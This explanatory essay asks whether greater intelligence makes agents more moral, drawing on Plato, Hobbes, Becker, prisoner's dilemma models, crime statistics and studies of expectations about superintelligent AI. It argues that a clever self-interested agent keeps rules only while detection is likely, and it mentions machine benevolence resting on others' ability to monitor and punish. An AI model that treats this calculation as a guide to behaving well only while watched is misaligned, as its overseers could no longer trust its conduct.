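# Does greater intelligence produce greater morality? The argument that keeping moral rules pays, and its limits

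## What does it mean to say that intelligence makes someone moral?

Philosophers have argued since antiquity about whether more intelligent agents are more moral, and psychologists and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have also taken up the question. In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates treats virtue as a kind of knowledge and concludes that nobody does wrong knowingly. Immanuel Kant based moral agency on rationality. David Hume thought reason and morality were independent, so someone could reason perfectly well and still want terrible things.

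People who expect intelligence to make someone moral usually give one of two reasons. Some appeal to prudence, the rational concern for one's own long-term interest. They argue that the people around a wrongdoer tend to punish him, and that a clever person will foresee this and behave. Others think that people can discover what is right by reasoning, and that whoever sees what is right will be moved to do it.

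Many people outside philosophy also expect intelligence to make someone more moral. Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, told 331 British adults either that AI would probably surpass human intelligence or that it would never match it. Those told that AI would probably surpass humans expected it to be more moral, by 3.20 to 2.57 on a seven-point scale, though both scores are low. A later study asked about a man named Tom, who takes a pill that raises his intelligence from very low to superhuman. Participants expected him to understand right and wrong better. They also expected him to care more about avoiding harm, helping others and being fair, even though Myers and Everett had told them that "intelligence" meant only the ability to achieve whatever goal he had. But they expected him to become somewhat more dangerous too. These studies measure what people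 believe, and those beliefs could be wrong.

### Knowing, doing and meaning it

"Intelligence makes people moral" can mean that intelligent people know better what is right, or that they do what is right more often. It can also mean that they do it for moral reasons, because it is right or because they care about the people it affects, and would do it even with nothing to gain.

Evidence for one of these claims may not be evidence for another. A good swindler knows which of his acts his victims would call wrong, and he needs that knowledge to deceive them. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, describes people who could write excellent ethics papers and give sound ethical advice without feeling any motivation to act on it. Philosophers call such a person an amoralist. Moral internalists, who hold that sincere moral judgement brings some motivation to act on it, deny that an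 amoralist's judgements are sincere. People can also do the right thing without moral motivation, as when a cashier counts out the right change only because the manager is watching.

Psychologists divide the study of moral development in a similar way. According to the review *Intelligence and Moral Development* (2025), some concentrate on moral reasoning, some on behaviour and some on moral feeling. So if clever people score higher on a test of moral reasoning, that supports the claim about knowing, but it doesn't show how they treat other people.

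The claim about doing also doesn't specify whom the agent treats well. The forum post *Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?* responds to the economist Scott Sumner, who thinks agents become more ethical as they become more intelligent. The post gives better than 90% odds that cooperators with an ethics at least as advanced as ours will dominate the world, but is much less confident that they will cooperate with us. A group can treat its own members scrupulously and outsiders ruthlessly, and a measure of cooperation among members would miss this.

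### Which intelligence, and what kind of link

Intelligence is the ability to learn, reason and solve problems. In practice, studies of people treat it as what cognitive tests measure, and the psychologist Keith Stanovich, whose work is discussed at length in *Intelligence and Moral Development*, argues for using the word only in this sense. Instrumental rationality, by contrast, is skill in choosing effective means to one's goals, whatever the goals are. Writers on machine intelligence mostly mean instrumental rationality when they write about intelligence. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* keeps the word "intelligence" but acknowledges that it has too many connotations and that "instrumental rationality" or "efficiency" would be a better term.

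A person can score well on ability tests and still choose poor means to an end because they lack a particular reasoning tool. The review gives a medical example. Two people in ten thousand have a disease, and a test for it detects 99% of those who have it but wrongly flags 5% of those who don't. If ten thousand people are tested, about 500 healthy people will test positive along with the two sick ones, so a patient who tests positive is very unlikely to be ill. Most people think such a patient is very likely ill. Doctors now learn this in training, but before they did, a bright doctor could make the same mistake and treat healthy patients.

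Neither tested ability nor instrumental rationality includes any particular goal. On a test, the examiner supplies the goal, and a poisoner who picks the right dose is being instrumentally rational. Some definitions of intelligence are broader. The review quotes one on which intelligence consists chiefly in getting right answers, and suggests that whatever gives us better answers in ethics would count towards moral development. That may be a reasonable way to talk, but it comes close to making the claim about knowing what is moral true by definition, because anyone who kept getting moral questions wrong would, to that extent, count as less intelligent. The question has an interesting answer only if we can recognise someone's intelligence before looking at their morals.

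Claims that intelligence makes someone moral also differ in strength. A single brilliant but wicked person refutes the claim that intelligence necessarily makes an agent moral, but not the claim that intelligent people tend to behave better. Dung makes the same distinction for machines, between being necessarily moral and being very likely moral, and the weaker claim would still be reassuring if true.

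Such a tendency may not be caused by intelligence itself, though. Cleverer people might steal less because they earn more, in which case a pill like Tom's would do little for anyone's honesty until it raised their income. *Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?* offers a similar impression, without data, about how humans treat cats and chickens. Greater wealth seems to have improved that treatment weakly, while greater intelligence does not. A correlation between intelligence and morality could therefore hide another cause, and the trend among humans might not carry over to agents for whom that cause is absent.

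### Three routes

In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Fox and Shulman (2010) distinguished three ways intelligence could lead to good conduct. They doubted that any of them would make a highly intelligent machine benevolent unless its builders took care to make it so.

1. Good conduct as a means. The agent behaves well because doing so serves its own ends.
2. A lasting disposition. The agent becomes the sort of agent that behaves well, and from then on does so without working out each time whether it pays.
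3. Valuing others for their own sake. The agent cares how things go for other people, and their welfare is among its ends.

The instrumental route to morality depends on other people. Cannon (2010), in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, reports a talk in which Fox traced instrumental benevolence to others' capacity to monitor, punish and reward. Punishment is one kind of sanction, a term that covers any bad consequence of a wrong for the person who did it, whether a legal penalty, a lost reputation, the withdrawal of other people's cooperation, or guilt. A more intelligent agent is better at foreseeing the sanctions that an act will eventually bring.

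According to Cannon, Fox named only two kinds of benevolence in that talk, one instrumental and one built into the agent's goals. A disposition such as honesty is easy to leave out of this division because it resembles both kinds. Someone may have acquired it for selfish reasons, such as wanting the trust that reliably honest people receive, so it looks instrumental. But once she has it, she tells the truth without first considering her own interest, so in daily life she looks like someone who simply values honesty. On this route, intelligence matters early, when she recognizes what sort of person it would be good to be.

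Valuing others is the hardest of the three for intelligence alone to produce. An entry on the forum LessWrong mentions an idea it credits to Kant, that people who first treat benevolence as a means can come to value it in its own right. It is plausible that such shifts happen, but that doesn't show that intelligence makes them more likely.

### A lost wallet

Suppose a clever man finds a wallet on an empty street. It holds $94 in cash, a key and the owner's business card.

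If he treats good conduct as a means, he compares what he would gain by returning the wallet with what he would gain by keeping it. If he expects a $10 reward and values the trouble of returning it at $5, returning it is worth $5 to him. Keeping it is worth $94, minus the chance of being traced times what that would cost him, say $1,000. With a 1% chance of discovery, keeping it is worth $84, so he keeps it. With a 10% chance, keeping it is worth minus $6, so he hands it in. He switches at about 9%. He should therefore be more honest near a security camera and less honest when the wallet holds more cash. If he is clever, he will judge the odds well, so on an empty street he will see that he is unlikely to be caught and keep the wallet. Guilt can change the result, because he may feel it even if nobody finds out. If the guilt of keeping the wallet would be as bad for him as losing about $80,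 he returns it even at 1%.

A man with a settled disposition to be honest doesn't calculate whether honesty pays. Neither the camera nor the amount should matter to him, at least until the amount is large enough to make him reconsider the kind of man he is. If he also values others for their own sake, he thinks about the owner. The key should then matter to him because she is locked out, even though it's worthless to anyone else, and he uses his intelligence to find her quickly.

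*Civic honesty around the globe* (Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar experiment, in which research assistants handed in 17,303 "lost" wallets at the counters of banks, hotels, post offices, museums and police stations in 40 countries. Employees contacted the owner of 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with the equivalent of $13.45. In the three countries where the team also tried $94.15, the rates were 46% with no money, 61% with the small sum and 72% with the large one. A group of 299 laypeople predicted that the rate in the United States would instead fall as the sum rose, from 73% to 65% to 55%, and 279 academic economists also predicted a drop, though a small one.

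People's greater honesty over fuller wallets is hard to explain as a calculation of self-interest. Cohn and colleagues checked whether fear of punishment could explain it, but cameras, bystanders and differences in American states' lost-property laws did not account for it. Removing the key from the wallet lowered reporting by 9.2 percentage points, which looks like concern for the owner. Survey respondents also said that keeping a fuller wallet would feel more like stealing, and the team concluded that people dislike seeing themselves as thieves. If that dislike counts as guilt, and guilt counts as a sanction, a defender of the instrumental route can still claim the result. I think that would be a weak defence, since a person who loses self-respect by stealing already has some morality.

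The people in the study were employees at a counter with a stranger looking at them, and Scientific American pointed out that passers-by who find a wallet on the street might act differently. The study also did not test whether cleverer employees were more honest.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The wallet example involves one person's choice. Much of morality concerns situations in which each person's outcome depends on what the other does, and the standard model for these is the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher usually get credit for discovering it at the RAND Corporation around 1950. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) opens with a story about two robbers in separate cells. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both would do better if both kept silent than if both confessed.

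New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's Dilemma* presents the dilemma as a card game with a banker. Each player lays a "cooperate" or "defect" card face down, and the banker awards points. The first number in each cell is your score.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| You defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, you get 5 for defecting and 3 for cooperating. If the other player defects, you get 1 for defecting and 0 for cooperating. Defecting gets you more in both cases, and the other player can reason the same way. So you both defect and get 1 each, when you could have had 3 each by cooperating. The same thing happens with any payoffs ranked in the same order. With these numbers, taking turns exploiting each other is also worse than steady cooperation, because it averages 2.5 a round instead of 3.

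More intelligence doesn't help the players here, because it only gets them to 1 and 1 faster. The players don't have to be selfish either, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. The points can stand for any goals, so two charities with different causes could also end up with 1 and 1.

A sanction can help by changing the payoffs. Defecting gains you 2 points more than cooperating if the other player cooperates, and 1 point more if the other player defects. If the penalty for defecting times its probability exceeds 2 points, cooperating is the better choice whatever the other player does. A 4-point penalty must therefore fall on defectors more than half the time, and a 20-point penalty more than one time in ten.

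### The enforcement argument

The instrumental route, written out in full, is the enforcement argument.

1. People usually enforce moral rules, so that someone who breaks one can usually expect a sanction.
2. The expected sanction usually costs the wrongdoer more than the wrong gains.
3. The more intelligent an agent is, the more reliably it sees when premises 1 and 2 hold.
4. An intelligent agent is prudent: it cares about its own long-term interest and acts on what it sees.
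5. So the more intelligent an agent is, the more reliably it keeps moral rules.
6. To keep moral rules reliably is to be moral.
7. So the more intelligent an agent is, the more moral it is.

Premises 1 and 2 describe the world the agent lives in and could be true in a village but false in a large city, so the argument can't establish a necessary link between intelligence and morality. Premise 4 adds a goal that isn't part of any definition of intelligence above, and many intelligent people act against it, for example by smoking. Premise 6 moves from doing right to being moral, and anyone who thinks motives matter has reason to reject that step, even if they accept premises 1 to 5.

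Even 5 doesn't quite follow, because of the word "usually". An agent who is better at judging when keeping a rule benefits her is also better at spotting the exceptions. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that she has 100 chances to break a rule, and keeping it benefits her in 90 of them. A prudent agent who misjudges one case in five keeps the rule 74 times: 72 times when it benefits her, and twice by mistake when it doesn't. A prudent agent with perfect judgment keeps it 90 times, which is the improvement the argument promises. But someone who keeps the rule because her mother told her to, without calculating, keeps it all 100 times, so teaching her to calculate would make her less moral.

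## Why would a purely self-interested person keep moral rules?

Someone who cares only about himself may still want rules, even ones that bind him too. In the *Republic* (translated by Paul Shorey, *Plato in Twelve Volumes*, 1930), Socrates' companion Glaucon argues that doing wrong is naturally good and suffering it bad, but that the harm of suffering wrong outweighs the benefit of doing it. People who have experienced both, and can't do wrong without also suffering it, agree not to wrong each other. They write laws and call whatever the laws command "just". Justice is thus a compromise between the best outcome, doing wrong with impunity, and the worst, suffering wrong with no means of revenge. On this account, anyone strong enough to do wrong safely would be mad to join the agreement. Glaucon doesn't believe it, but he argues for it as strongly as he can so that Socrates will have to answer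 it.

The philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf turned Glaucon's bargain into a game in *The Invisible Foole* (2009). A just person cooperates with anyone who isn't unjust and retaliates against anyone who is. An unjust person tries to exploit everybody, and a victim is helpless. The table ranks your own outcomes from 1st (best) to 5th (worst).

| | Others are victims | Others are just | Others are unjust |
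|---|---|---|---|
| You are a victim | 3rd | 3rd | 5th |
| You are just | 3rd | 2nd | 4th |
| You are unjust | 1st | 4th | 4th |

If everyone else is just, you get your second-best outcome by being just and only your fourth-best by being unjust, because just people fight back. Nobody then gains by switching alone, so universal justice is stable. Universal injustice is also stable, but only barely. Among unjust people you do equally badly whether you are just or unjust, so you lose nothing by becoming just, and once you do, the people who deal with you do best by becoming just too.

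Injustice against victims, though, gets a selfish person the best outcome in the table. The bargain gives him a reason to respect people only if they can hurt him back, so it gives him no reason to spare an infant. To protect the helpless, someone else has to punish those who harm them.

### Someone to do the punishing

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes gave the job of enforcing agreements to a sovereign. Vanderschraaf explains that Hobbes defined a law of nature as a rule against destroying yourself or giving up the means of staying alive, which makes obeying such laws prudent by definition. One of these laws tells people to keep their covenants. But suppose you pay a builder in advance for work that will take him a month. If he is purely selfish, he has good reason to disappear with your money. Hobbes attributed this reasoning to a character he called the Foole. Part of Hobbes's reply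 was that nobody would knowingly deal with such a man again. He also held that promises aren't covenants when neither side has yet performed and there is no civil power to make them perform.

A sovereign who punishes cheating makes it the worse choice for the builder, as a penalty does in the prisoner's dilemma. The builder has a selfish reason to want this. If no court could punish him for cheating you, you wouldn't trust him enough to pay in advance, and he would lose the job. He would gain even more if the court punished every builder except him, while his customers believed it would punish him too.

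Hobbes's sovereign still has to decide how to punish. Cesare Beccaria argued in *On Crimes and Punishments* (1764) that swift and certain punishment deters best, and that a mild penalty can work if it reliably follows the crime. He imagined a poor man reasoning his way into theft. The man thinks that the rich made the laws and have never set foot in a hut like his. If he robs them, he will have years of freedom and pleasure, followed by a single day of suffering. He has weighed the consequences, and a terrible but brief and distant punishment doesn't deter him. Beccaria wanted to replace the death penalty with long penal servitude, partly because he thought it would frighten such a man more.

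Jeremy Bentham, the English utilitarian, also thought people weigh the gain from a crime against the pain likely to follow. He wanted penalties to rise with the seriousness of the offence. If rape and murder both carry the death penalty, a rapist faces no extra punishment for killing the only witness.

### Becker's formula

The economist Gary Becker put this weighing into a formula. According to Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, a person commits an offence if he expects more utility from it than from spending his time and resources in some other way. Utility is a measure of how much he values an outcome. The expected utility of the offence is

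p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where p is the chance of conviction, Y is the gain (including any thrill), f is the punishment expressed in money, and U turns money into utility. Becker drew the conclusion that criminals need not have unusual motives. Their benefits and costs differ from other people's.

A risk-neutral agent cares only about the average result. If he has no better use for his time, he offends whenever the gain exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of punishment. If the gain is 1,000 and the penalty is 6,000, the penalty deters him only when the chance of punishment is above one in six, or about 16.7%. At a 20% chance, the expected penalty is 1,200, which is more than the gain, so he complies. At 10%, the expected penalty is 600, so he offends and gains 400 on average.

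Most people aren't risk-neutral, and most wrongs have bad consequences for the wrongdoer besides legal punishment. Suppose the agent starts with savings of 10,000. The table shows how low the chance of punishment must be for him to offend. The gain and the legal penalty are the same in every row.

| The agent | Offends below |
|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 16.7% |
| Risk-averse (utility grows with the square root of wealth) | 14.3% |
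| Risk-loving (utility grows with the square of wealth) | 21.9% |
| Risk-neutral, and would also lose 4,000 in reputation if convicted | 10% |
| Risk-neutral, and would feel guilt worth 500 in any case | 8.3% |

A risk-averse agent dislikes a loss of 6,000 more than six times as much as he likes a gain of 1,000, so a smaller chance of punishment will deter him than would deter a risk-neutral one. A lost reputation adds to the penalty. Guilt reduces the gain itself, as it did for the man with the wallet. If the guilt is at least as bad for him as losing 1,000, he complies even when he is certain to escape punishment.

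Reputation can also suffer without a conviction, because neighbours don't need proof beyond reasonable doubt to stop lending a man their tools. If the agent with a 10% chance of conviction also faces a 25% chance that his acquaintances will work out what he did, which would cost him 4,000, he expects to lose 600 to the court and 1,000 to gossip, so he complies after all. This is probably the strongest defence of the enforcement argument for ordinary life in a small community, where people know each other's business and talk about it.

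### What cleverness does to the odds

An agent whose chance of punishment falls from 20% to 10% goes from complying to offending, and he may have lowered it purely by being clever, for example by wearing gloves, picking a night when the guard is off duty and telling nobody. He is no greedier than before and just as prudent, and the law hasn't changed. The chance of punishment therefore depends partly on him, whereas in the enforcement argument it is a fact about the world that a clever person only sees more accurately.

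Glaucon makes the same point by comparing the perfectly unjust man to a first-rate pilot or doctor, who knows what his skill can achieve and attempts nothing beyond it. The unjust man likewise attempts only the wrongs he can get away with. If one is discovered, he can talk his way out or use his friends and money. Glaucon calls a wrongdoer who gets caught a bungler. His story of a ring that makes its wearer invisible describes the extreme case, in which there is no chance of punishment.

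Becker lists intelligence among the reasons that the chance of conviction and the punishment vary from person to person, then uses averages for simplicity. Averages are reasonable for deciding how many police to hire, but they can't show whether the cleverest offenders face the same odds as everyone else.

A government can respond by raising the penalty. If it is 12,000 instead of 6,000, the risk-neutral agent offends only when the chance of being caught is below 8.3%, so at 10% he complies again, until he finds a way to lower the chance to 8%. Bentham recommended something like this when he wrote that the less certain a punishment is, the more severe it should be. Harsher sentences also save money because they can substitute for police and judges. Becker suggests that this is why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries combined severe punishments with a low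 chance of capture. But juries may refuse to convict if the punishment is very harsh, which lowers the chance of punishment again. And if every crime carries a terrible penalty, the law no longer deters a thief from committing worse crimes.

Intelligence can also give a self-interested person more reason to obey the rules. Prison costs more to someone who could earn well outside it, as Becker points out, and a better legal income makes crime less attractive. If the clever agent has a good career, a sentence that costs another man 6,000 might cost him 12,000. Even if he cuts his chance of punishment to 10%, he expects to lose 1,200 for a gain of 1,000, so he stays honest.

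The argument that clever people have more to lose seems stronger than the claim that they merely see the risk more clearly. But whether a clever person has much to lose depends on where he lives and how people there treat him. A brilliant man whom nobody will employ is still less likely to be punished, but he doesn't have more to lose. The argument also works best when the gain from breaking a rule is modest. If the gain were ten times larger, at 10,000, and the chance of punishment were 10%, the penalty would have to exceed 100,000 to keep a self-interested person honest.

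### How often the police find someone to charge

Official figures for theft don't support the enforcement argument's premise that people usually enforce moral rules. The Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2025 to 2026* (2026) reports that police had charged or summonsed someone for 9.1% of the thefts they recorded in the year to March 2026, and had closed 69.4% without identifying a suspect. The table gives the Home Office rates for several offences. The last column shows how large the penalty would have to be to cancel a gain of 1,000 for a risk-neutral offender if every charge led to punishment.

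| Offence | Charged or summonsed | Penalty that cancels a gain of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Homicide | 61.5% | about 1,600 |
| Shoplifting | 23.2% | about 4,300 |
| Robbery | 10.5% | about 9,500 |
| All theft | 9.1% | about 11,000 |
| Residential burglary | 5.0% | 20,000 |
| Vehicle offences | 2.8% | about 36,000 |

The rate for homicides will probably rise, because those investigations take a long time. For homicides recorded in the year to March 2023, the rate was 58.2% when the Home Office first published it and has since reached 77.6%.

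American figures follow the same pattern. According to the FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026), police cleared 47.4% of reported violent crimes and 17.4% of reported property crimes. The newsletter post *Murders in 2025 Were Likely Solved at the Highest Rate This Century* puts the clearance rate for murder at 66.5%, up from around 50% in 2021 and 2022. These rates aren't directly comparable with the British ones, because the FBI counts a crime as cleared if police arrest someone or close the case by "exceptional means", such as when the suspect has died.

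Fraud would be a particularly good test, because it depends more on intelligence than on physical strength. But the Home Office left it out of the 2026 bulletin while the City of London Police, who collect fraud reports, moved to a new system. This is a large omission, since survey estimates in the Office for National Statistics' *Crime in England and Wales* put fraud at 4.5 million incidents in the year to March 2026, against 2.6 million for theft.

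A thief's chance of punishment for any one theft is lower than the charge rate, since some victims never call the police and some defendants go free. But the risk grows over a career. If each theft carries a separate 9.1% chance of a charge, someone who steals twenty times has about an 85% chance of facing at least one. That may be why people think thieves get caught in the end. At the vehicle-crime rate of 2.8%, however, the chance over twenty offences is only 43%. A clever thief can therefore improve his odds by choosing what to steal. Shops have cameras, and their staff sometimes detain the thief on the spot, whereas the police close 83.2% of vehicle offences without identifying a suspect.

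So the premise that people usually enforce the rules is false for theft, if "usually" means more often than not. But the enforcement argument doesn't need this premise, because a rare punishment can still deter a prudent person if it is severe enough. A solicitor who steals a £30 shirt risks her career, so even a one-in-a-hundred chance of being caught should deter her. For a man who already has a criminal record and has no job to lose, the same shirt may well be worth the risk.

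A defender should therefore rely on the argument's second premise, about expected loss, which is harder to check than a clearance rate. That premise also depends on what the agent believes. If most people overestimate their chance of being caught, a clever person who looked up the figures would lose one reason to be honest.

### Certainty and severity

For a risk-neutral offender, doubling the chance of punishment has the same effect as doubling the punishment. But Becker reports that people with experience as judges generally agreed with Beccaria that the chance matters more. He cites two studies from the 1960s, by Smigel and by Ehrlich, which compared American states on seven serious crimes. States with a higher chance of conviction had fewer offences, and so did states with heavier punishments. The chance of conviction usually had the larger effect. A 10% rise in either generally went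 with a fall in crime of less than 10%.

Becker inferred that offenders like risk, and the risk-loving agent in the earlier table shows why. He offends when he has a 20% chance of losing 6,000. He stops if the chance rises by a tenth, to 22%, but not if the penalty rises by a tenth, to 6,600, even though his average loss is the same in both cases. He enjoys a gamble with a good chance of going unpunished, so a higher chance of conviction puts him off more than a larger penalty does.

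Impatience is a more ordinary explanation than a fondness for risk. Someone who hardly thinks beyond next month will worry about an arrest next week but not about the eighth year of a prison sentence. Such a person is imprudent by definition. Longer sentences should therefore deter far-sighted people most, though they were already the least likely to rob anyone.

The studies are old, and they measured the chance of conviction by dividing convictions by offences, which could exaggerate its effect on crime. If one state records more of its crimes than another, its offence count is higher and its conviction rate is lower, which looks like deterrence even if no criminal has changed his behaviour. Becker says that these conviction rates contain a large error. Prison also reduces crime by keeping offenders off the streets, so part of the apparent effect of heavier sentences may not be deterrence.

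If the certainty of punishment deters people more than its severity, the enforcement argument is weaker for clever offenders. A clever offender can greatly reduce his chance of being caught and convicted, even though he can do little about the sentence the law sets.

### Wrongs that no court punishes

Courts enforce only part of morality. They punish perjury and fraud, and they make people honour contracts or pay damages. No court will punish a man for lying to a friend about why he missed her wedding, or for breaking a promise to visit his mother in hospital. A purely self-interested person's reason to avoid wrongs like these depends entirely on informal sanctions.

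The social penalties for breaking moral rules can be heavy. In the *Republic*, Glaucon's brother Adeimantus observes that fathers who urge their sons to be just praise the good name that justice brings, and the public offices and marriages that come with it, rather than justice itself. David Hume, whom Vanderschraaf quotes, thought that whoever makes a promise exposes himself to "the penalty of never being trusted again" if he breaks it. For someone who lives by making deals, that could cost more than most fines.

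But people can hold a wrong against someone only if they find out about it, and some wrongs are much easier to find out about than others. A mother in hospital knows when a promised visit didn't happen, but a friend who believes a lie about a wedding doesn't know there is anything to forgive. Because a successful lie hides the wrong, a good liar is unlikely to be caught. If a lie gains him 50 and exposure would lose him 1,000, he comes out ahead on average whenever the chance of exposure is below 5%. We should therefore expect a clever and purely selfish man to keep his promises more reliably than he tells the truth.

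In an ancient Greek dramatic fragment, which some attribute to Critias and others to Euripides, a speaker says that laws stopped people from committing violence openly but not from doing wrong in secret. So a shrewd man invented gods who see every act and hear every word. In Becker's terms, such a god raises the chance of detection to 100%, for lies as well as for theft. But this deters only people who believe in the god, so it would not deter the shrewd man who invented him.

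## What if the wrong could never be traced?

Glaucon's ring, unlike an all-seeing god, lowers the chance of detection to zero, which removes most of what the enforcement argument relies on. Hobbes's Foole and David Hume's sensible knave have no such ring, so each must judge for himself when a wrong is worth the risk.

| | The wrong | Who finds out | His reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shepherd with the ring | Kills a king and takes his throne | Nobody sees him do it | Glaucon goes on to imagine an unjust man whose reputation is perfect |
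| The Foole | Takes the benefit of a covenant and doesn't do his own part | The other party, and perhaps everyone | He expects to keep enough of it, or to become too powerful to need it |
| The sensible knave | Cheats when it seems safe and is honest the rest of the time | Probably nobody | Good, and mostly deserved |

### The ring

In *The Republic*, the ring belongs to a shepherd who serves the king of Lydia. An earthquake opens the ground where his flock is feeding, and he climbs down and finds a hollow bronze horse with a corpse inside. He takes a gold ring from the corpse. Later, sitting among the other shepherds, he happens to turn the ring's setting towards his palm, and they start talking as if he had left. He tests the ring several times, then arranges to go to court as a messenger, where he seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and becomes king.

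Glaucon imagines two such rings, one for a just man and one for an unjust man. He predicts that both men would steal from the market and kill whomever they liked, and adds that this would be sensible. Onlookers would think a man who never used his ring was an idiot, though they would praise him in public for fear of being wronged themselves. Glaucon may be too pessimistic about people, but even if most just men never used the ring, a purely prudent man would still need a reason to follow their example.

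The story mixes secrecy with power. Vanderschraaf notes that the ring makes the shepherd invisible but not invulnerable, so a blind assassin with sharp hearing could still kill him. He could also have stayed a shepherd and robbed people who never learned who had the ring. Once he is king, he relies more on his guards than on hiding.

Glaucon then proposes a stricter test. He imagines an unjust man with the best possible reputation for justice and a just man with the worst, each keeping his reputation until death. The just man is whipped, racked, blinded by burning and impaled. Glaucon asks which of the two is happier. His brother Adeimantus rules out an appeal to the gods. He argues that they may not exist or may not care what people do, and that if the poets are right that sacrifices win them over, a thief can pay for the sacrifices out of his profits.

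### Plato's account of the just soul

Socrates can't appeal to courts, reputation or gods, so he argues that injustice harms the wrongdoer directly. He divides the soul into reason, appetite and spirit, which is the source of anger and pride. He reasons that nothing can do opposite things at the same time with the same part of itself, so if a thirsty man refuses to drink, one part of him wants the water and another forbids it. Socrates also tells of Leontius, who wanted to look at some corpses at a place of execution. He struggled, gave in, and then cursed his own eyes. His anger opposed his desire, so Socrates concludes that spirit and appetite are different parts.

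In a just soul, reason rules, spirit supports it and appetite obeys. Injustice is a revolt against this order. Socrates compares justice to health, and Glaucon agrees that if life with a ruined body isn't worth living, however much food and money one has, then life with a ruined soul can't be either.

Later in the *Republic*, Plato illustrates this with a creature made of a many-headed beast, a lion and a man, all inside a human skin. Anyone who claims that injustice benefits us is claiming that we benefit from feeding the beast and starving the man. Socrates says that selling your own son or daughter to cruel masters could never benefit you, however much gold you received, so taking gold can't benefit you if it enslaves the best part of yourself. Plato describes a tyrannical soul as always poor, never satisfied and full of fear. Socrates argues that the most miserable man is someone with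 a tyrant's nature who has the bad luck to become an actual tyrant, so on this view the shepherd's success was the worst thing that could have happened to him.

This reply applies even to someone with the ring, because the harm doesn't depend on anyone finding out. Vanderschraaf calls it a justice-Platonist defence. It relies on a good that only just people can have, whereas what he calls justice-conventionalism relies on the good treatment that just people receive from others.

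But Plato still has to connect an orderly soul with ordinary honesty. Socrates asks whether a man with such a soul would steal gold left with him for safekeeping, and Glaucon agrees without argument that he wouldn't. Yet the perfectly unjust man whom Glaucon compared to a skilled pilot seems orderly enough. An embezzler who gets up early, drinks little and moves a small sum every month doesn't much resemble a frantic tyrant.

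Plato can answer that the embezzler's reason serves his appetites instead of ruling them. For Plato, reason has its own aims, including wisdom and the good of the whole soul. If being intelligent means being ruled by reason of this kind, then an intelligent person will be just. But the embezzler is very good at choosing means to his ends, and may score very well on a cognitive test, even though reason does not rule his soul.

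Plato's comparison with health also leaves open how much harm each wrong does. A single theft might harm the soul only as much as a cold harms the body, and a prudent person would accept a cold in exchange for a fortune. To pass Glaucon's test, Plato needs the inner good of justice to outweigh even torture on the rack.

### The Foole's covenant

Hobbes's challenger in chapter 15 of *Leviathan*, *Of Other Laws of Nature*, is the Foole, who has said in his heart that there is no such thing as justice. *Hobbes's Fool the Insipiens, and the Tyrant-King* (Springborg, 2010) traces the phrase to a psalm in which a fool says that there is no God, which Hobbes's Foole also believes. The Foole doesn't deny that people make covenants or that they call breaking them unjust, but he asks whether a man with no God to fear might sometimes have good reason to break one.

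The hard case arises when the other side has already performed, as when the builder has your money. The philosopher Gregory Kavka called breaking such a covenant an offensive violation. A person commits a defensive violation when he breaks a rule because he expects others to break it and doesn't want them to exploit him. Hobbes permits defensive violations, so he disagrees with the Foole only about offensive ones.

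The Foole's argument doesn't depend on secrecy, since you know which builder cheated you. Hobbes's own examples are even more public. One is an heir who kills his father to take the crown. English law seemed to favour such men, since an heir's conviction for treason became void as soon as he inherited the crown. The Foole thinks injustice is especially reasonable when the prize is so large that the winner can ignore other people's insults and power.

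Hobbes's reply goes roughly like this:

1. We should judge an act by what the agent could foresee. If a reckless act happens to turn out well, it was still reckless.
2. Where there is no common power, everyone is an enemy, and nobody can survive without allies.
3. A man who breaks his covenant declares, in effect, that he thinks it reasonable to deceive people who help him.
4. Allies who understand this won't accept him or keep him, so he can have allies only if they make a mistake.
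5. He can't reasonably count on their mistakes.
6. So breaking his covenant is unreasonable, even if he survives.

Hobbes treats rebellion the same way. A rebel can't reasonably expect to win, and if he does, he has taught others how to overthrow him.

Step 3 is true only if the allies learn of the breach and can tell it was deliberate. Step 5 is weaker still, because people often misjudge whom to trust, and a confidence trickster makes a living by predicting when they will. A cleverer man can foresee more of these errors, though Hobbes may be right that an ordinary man can't foresee them.

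The reply is strongest when expulsion would be fatal. Suppose a man would gain 1,000 by breaking a covenant. If losing his allies would be as bad for him as losing 1,000,000, a risk of discovery above 0.1% is enough to deter him. If he lives in a peaceful city, where losing his partners and moving to another district would be as bad as losing 20,000, the risk has to exceed 5%. A government that protects everyone's life therefore weakens Hobbes's argument for keeping covenants, though its courts give people another reason to keep them.

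### Did Hobbes answer the Foole?

Hobbes writes that the Foole speaks in his heart "and sometimes also with his tongue", and commentators disagree about whether he meant to refute the silent Foole or the outspoken one. Robson (2015) reviews the dispute in *Two Psychological Defenses of Hobbes's Claim Against the "Fool"*. Kinch Hoekstra argues that Hobbes was mainly answering the outspoken Foole. This reading fits Hobbes's remark that the covenant-breaker "declareth" his opinion, and it makes the reply convincing, since only an idiot would tell his allies that he plans to cheat them. Peter Hayes objects that only the silent Foole is worth arguing against. Robson agrees that the secret cheat is the important one, because any argument that defeats him will also defeat the cheat who declares his view.

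Hoekstra's reading saves Hobbes's reply by narrowing it. On this reading, Hobbes would tell a man to follow his interest if it ever did conflict with his covenant. A silent Foole who could safely break his covenant could therefore use Hobbes's view to justify doing so.

Jean Hampton and David Gauthier take Hobbes to claim that a person's interest never conflicts with keeping his covenants, so the Foole has miscalculated. A single breach whose profit the agent could have foreseen would refute this bold thesis. William Connolly reads Hobbes as allowing such conflicts and holding that a person should keep the covenant anyway. That is a respectable moral view, but it gives a selfish man no selfish reason to comply.

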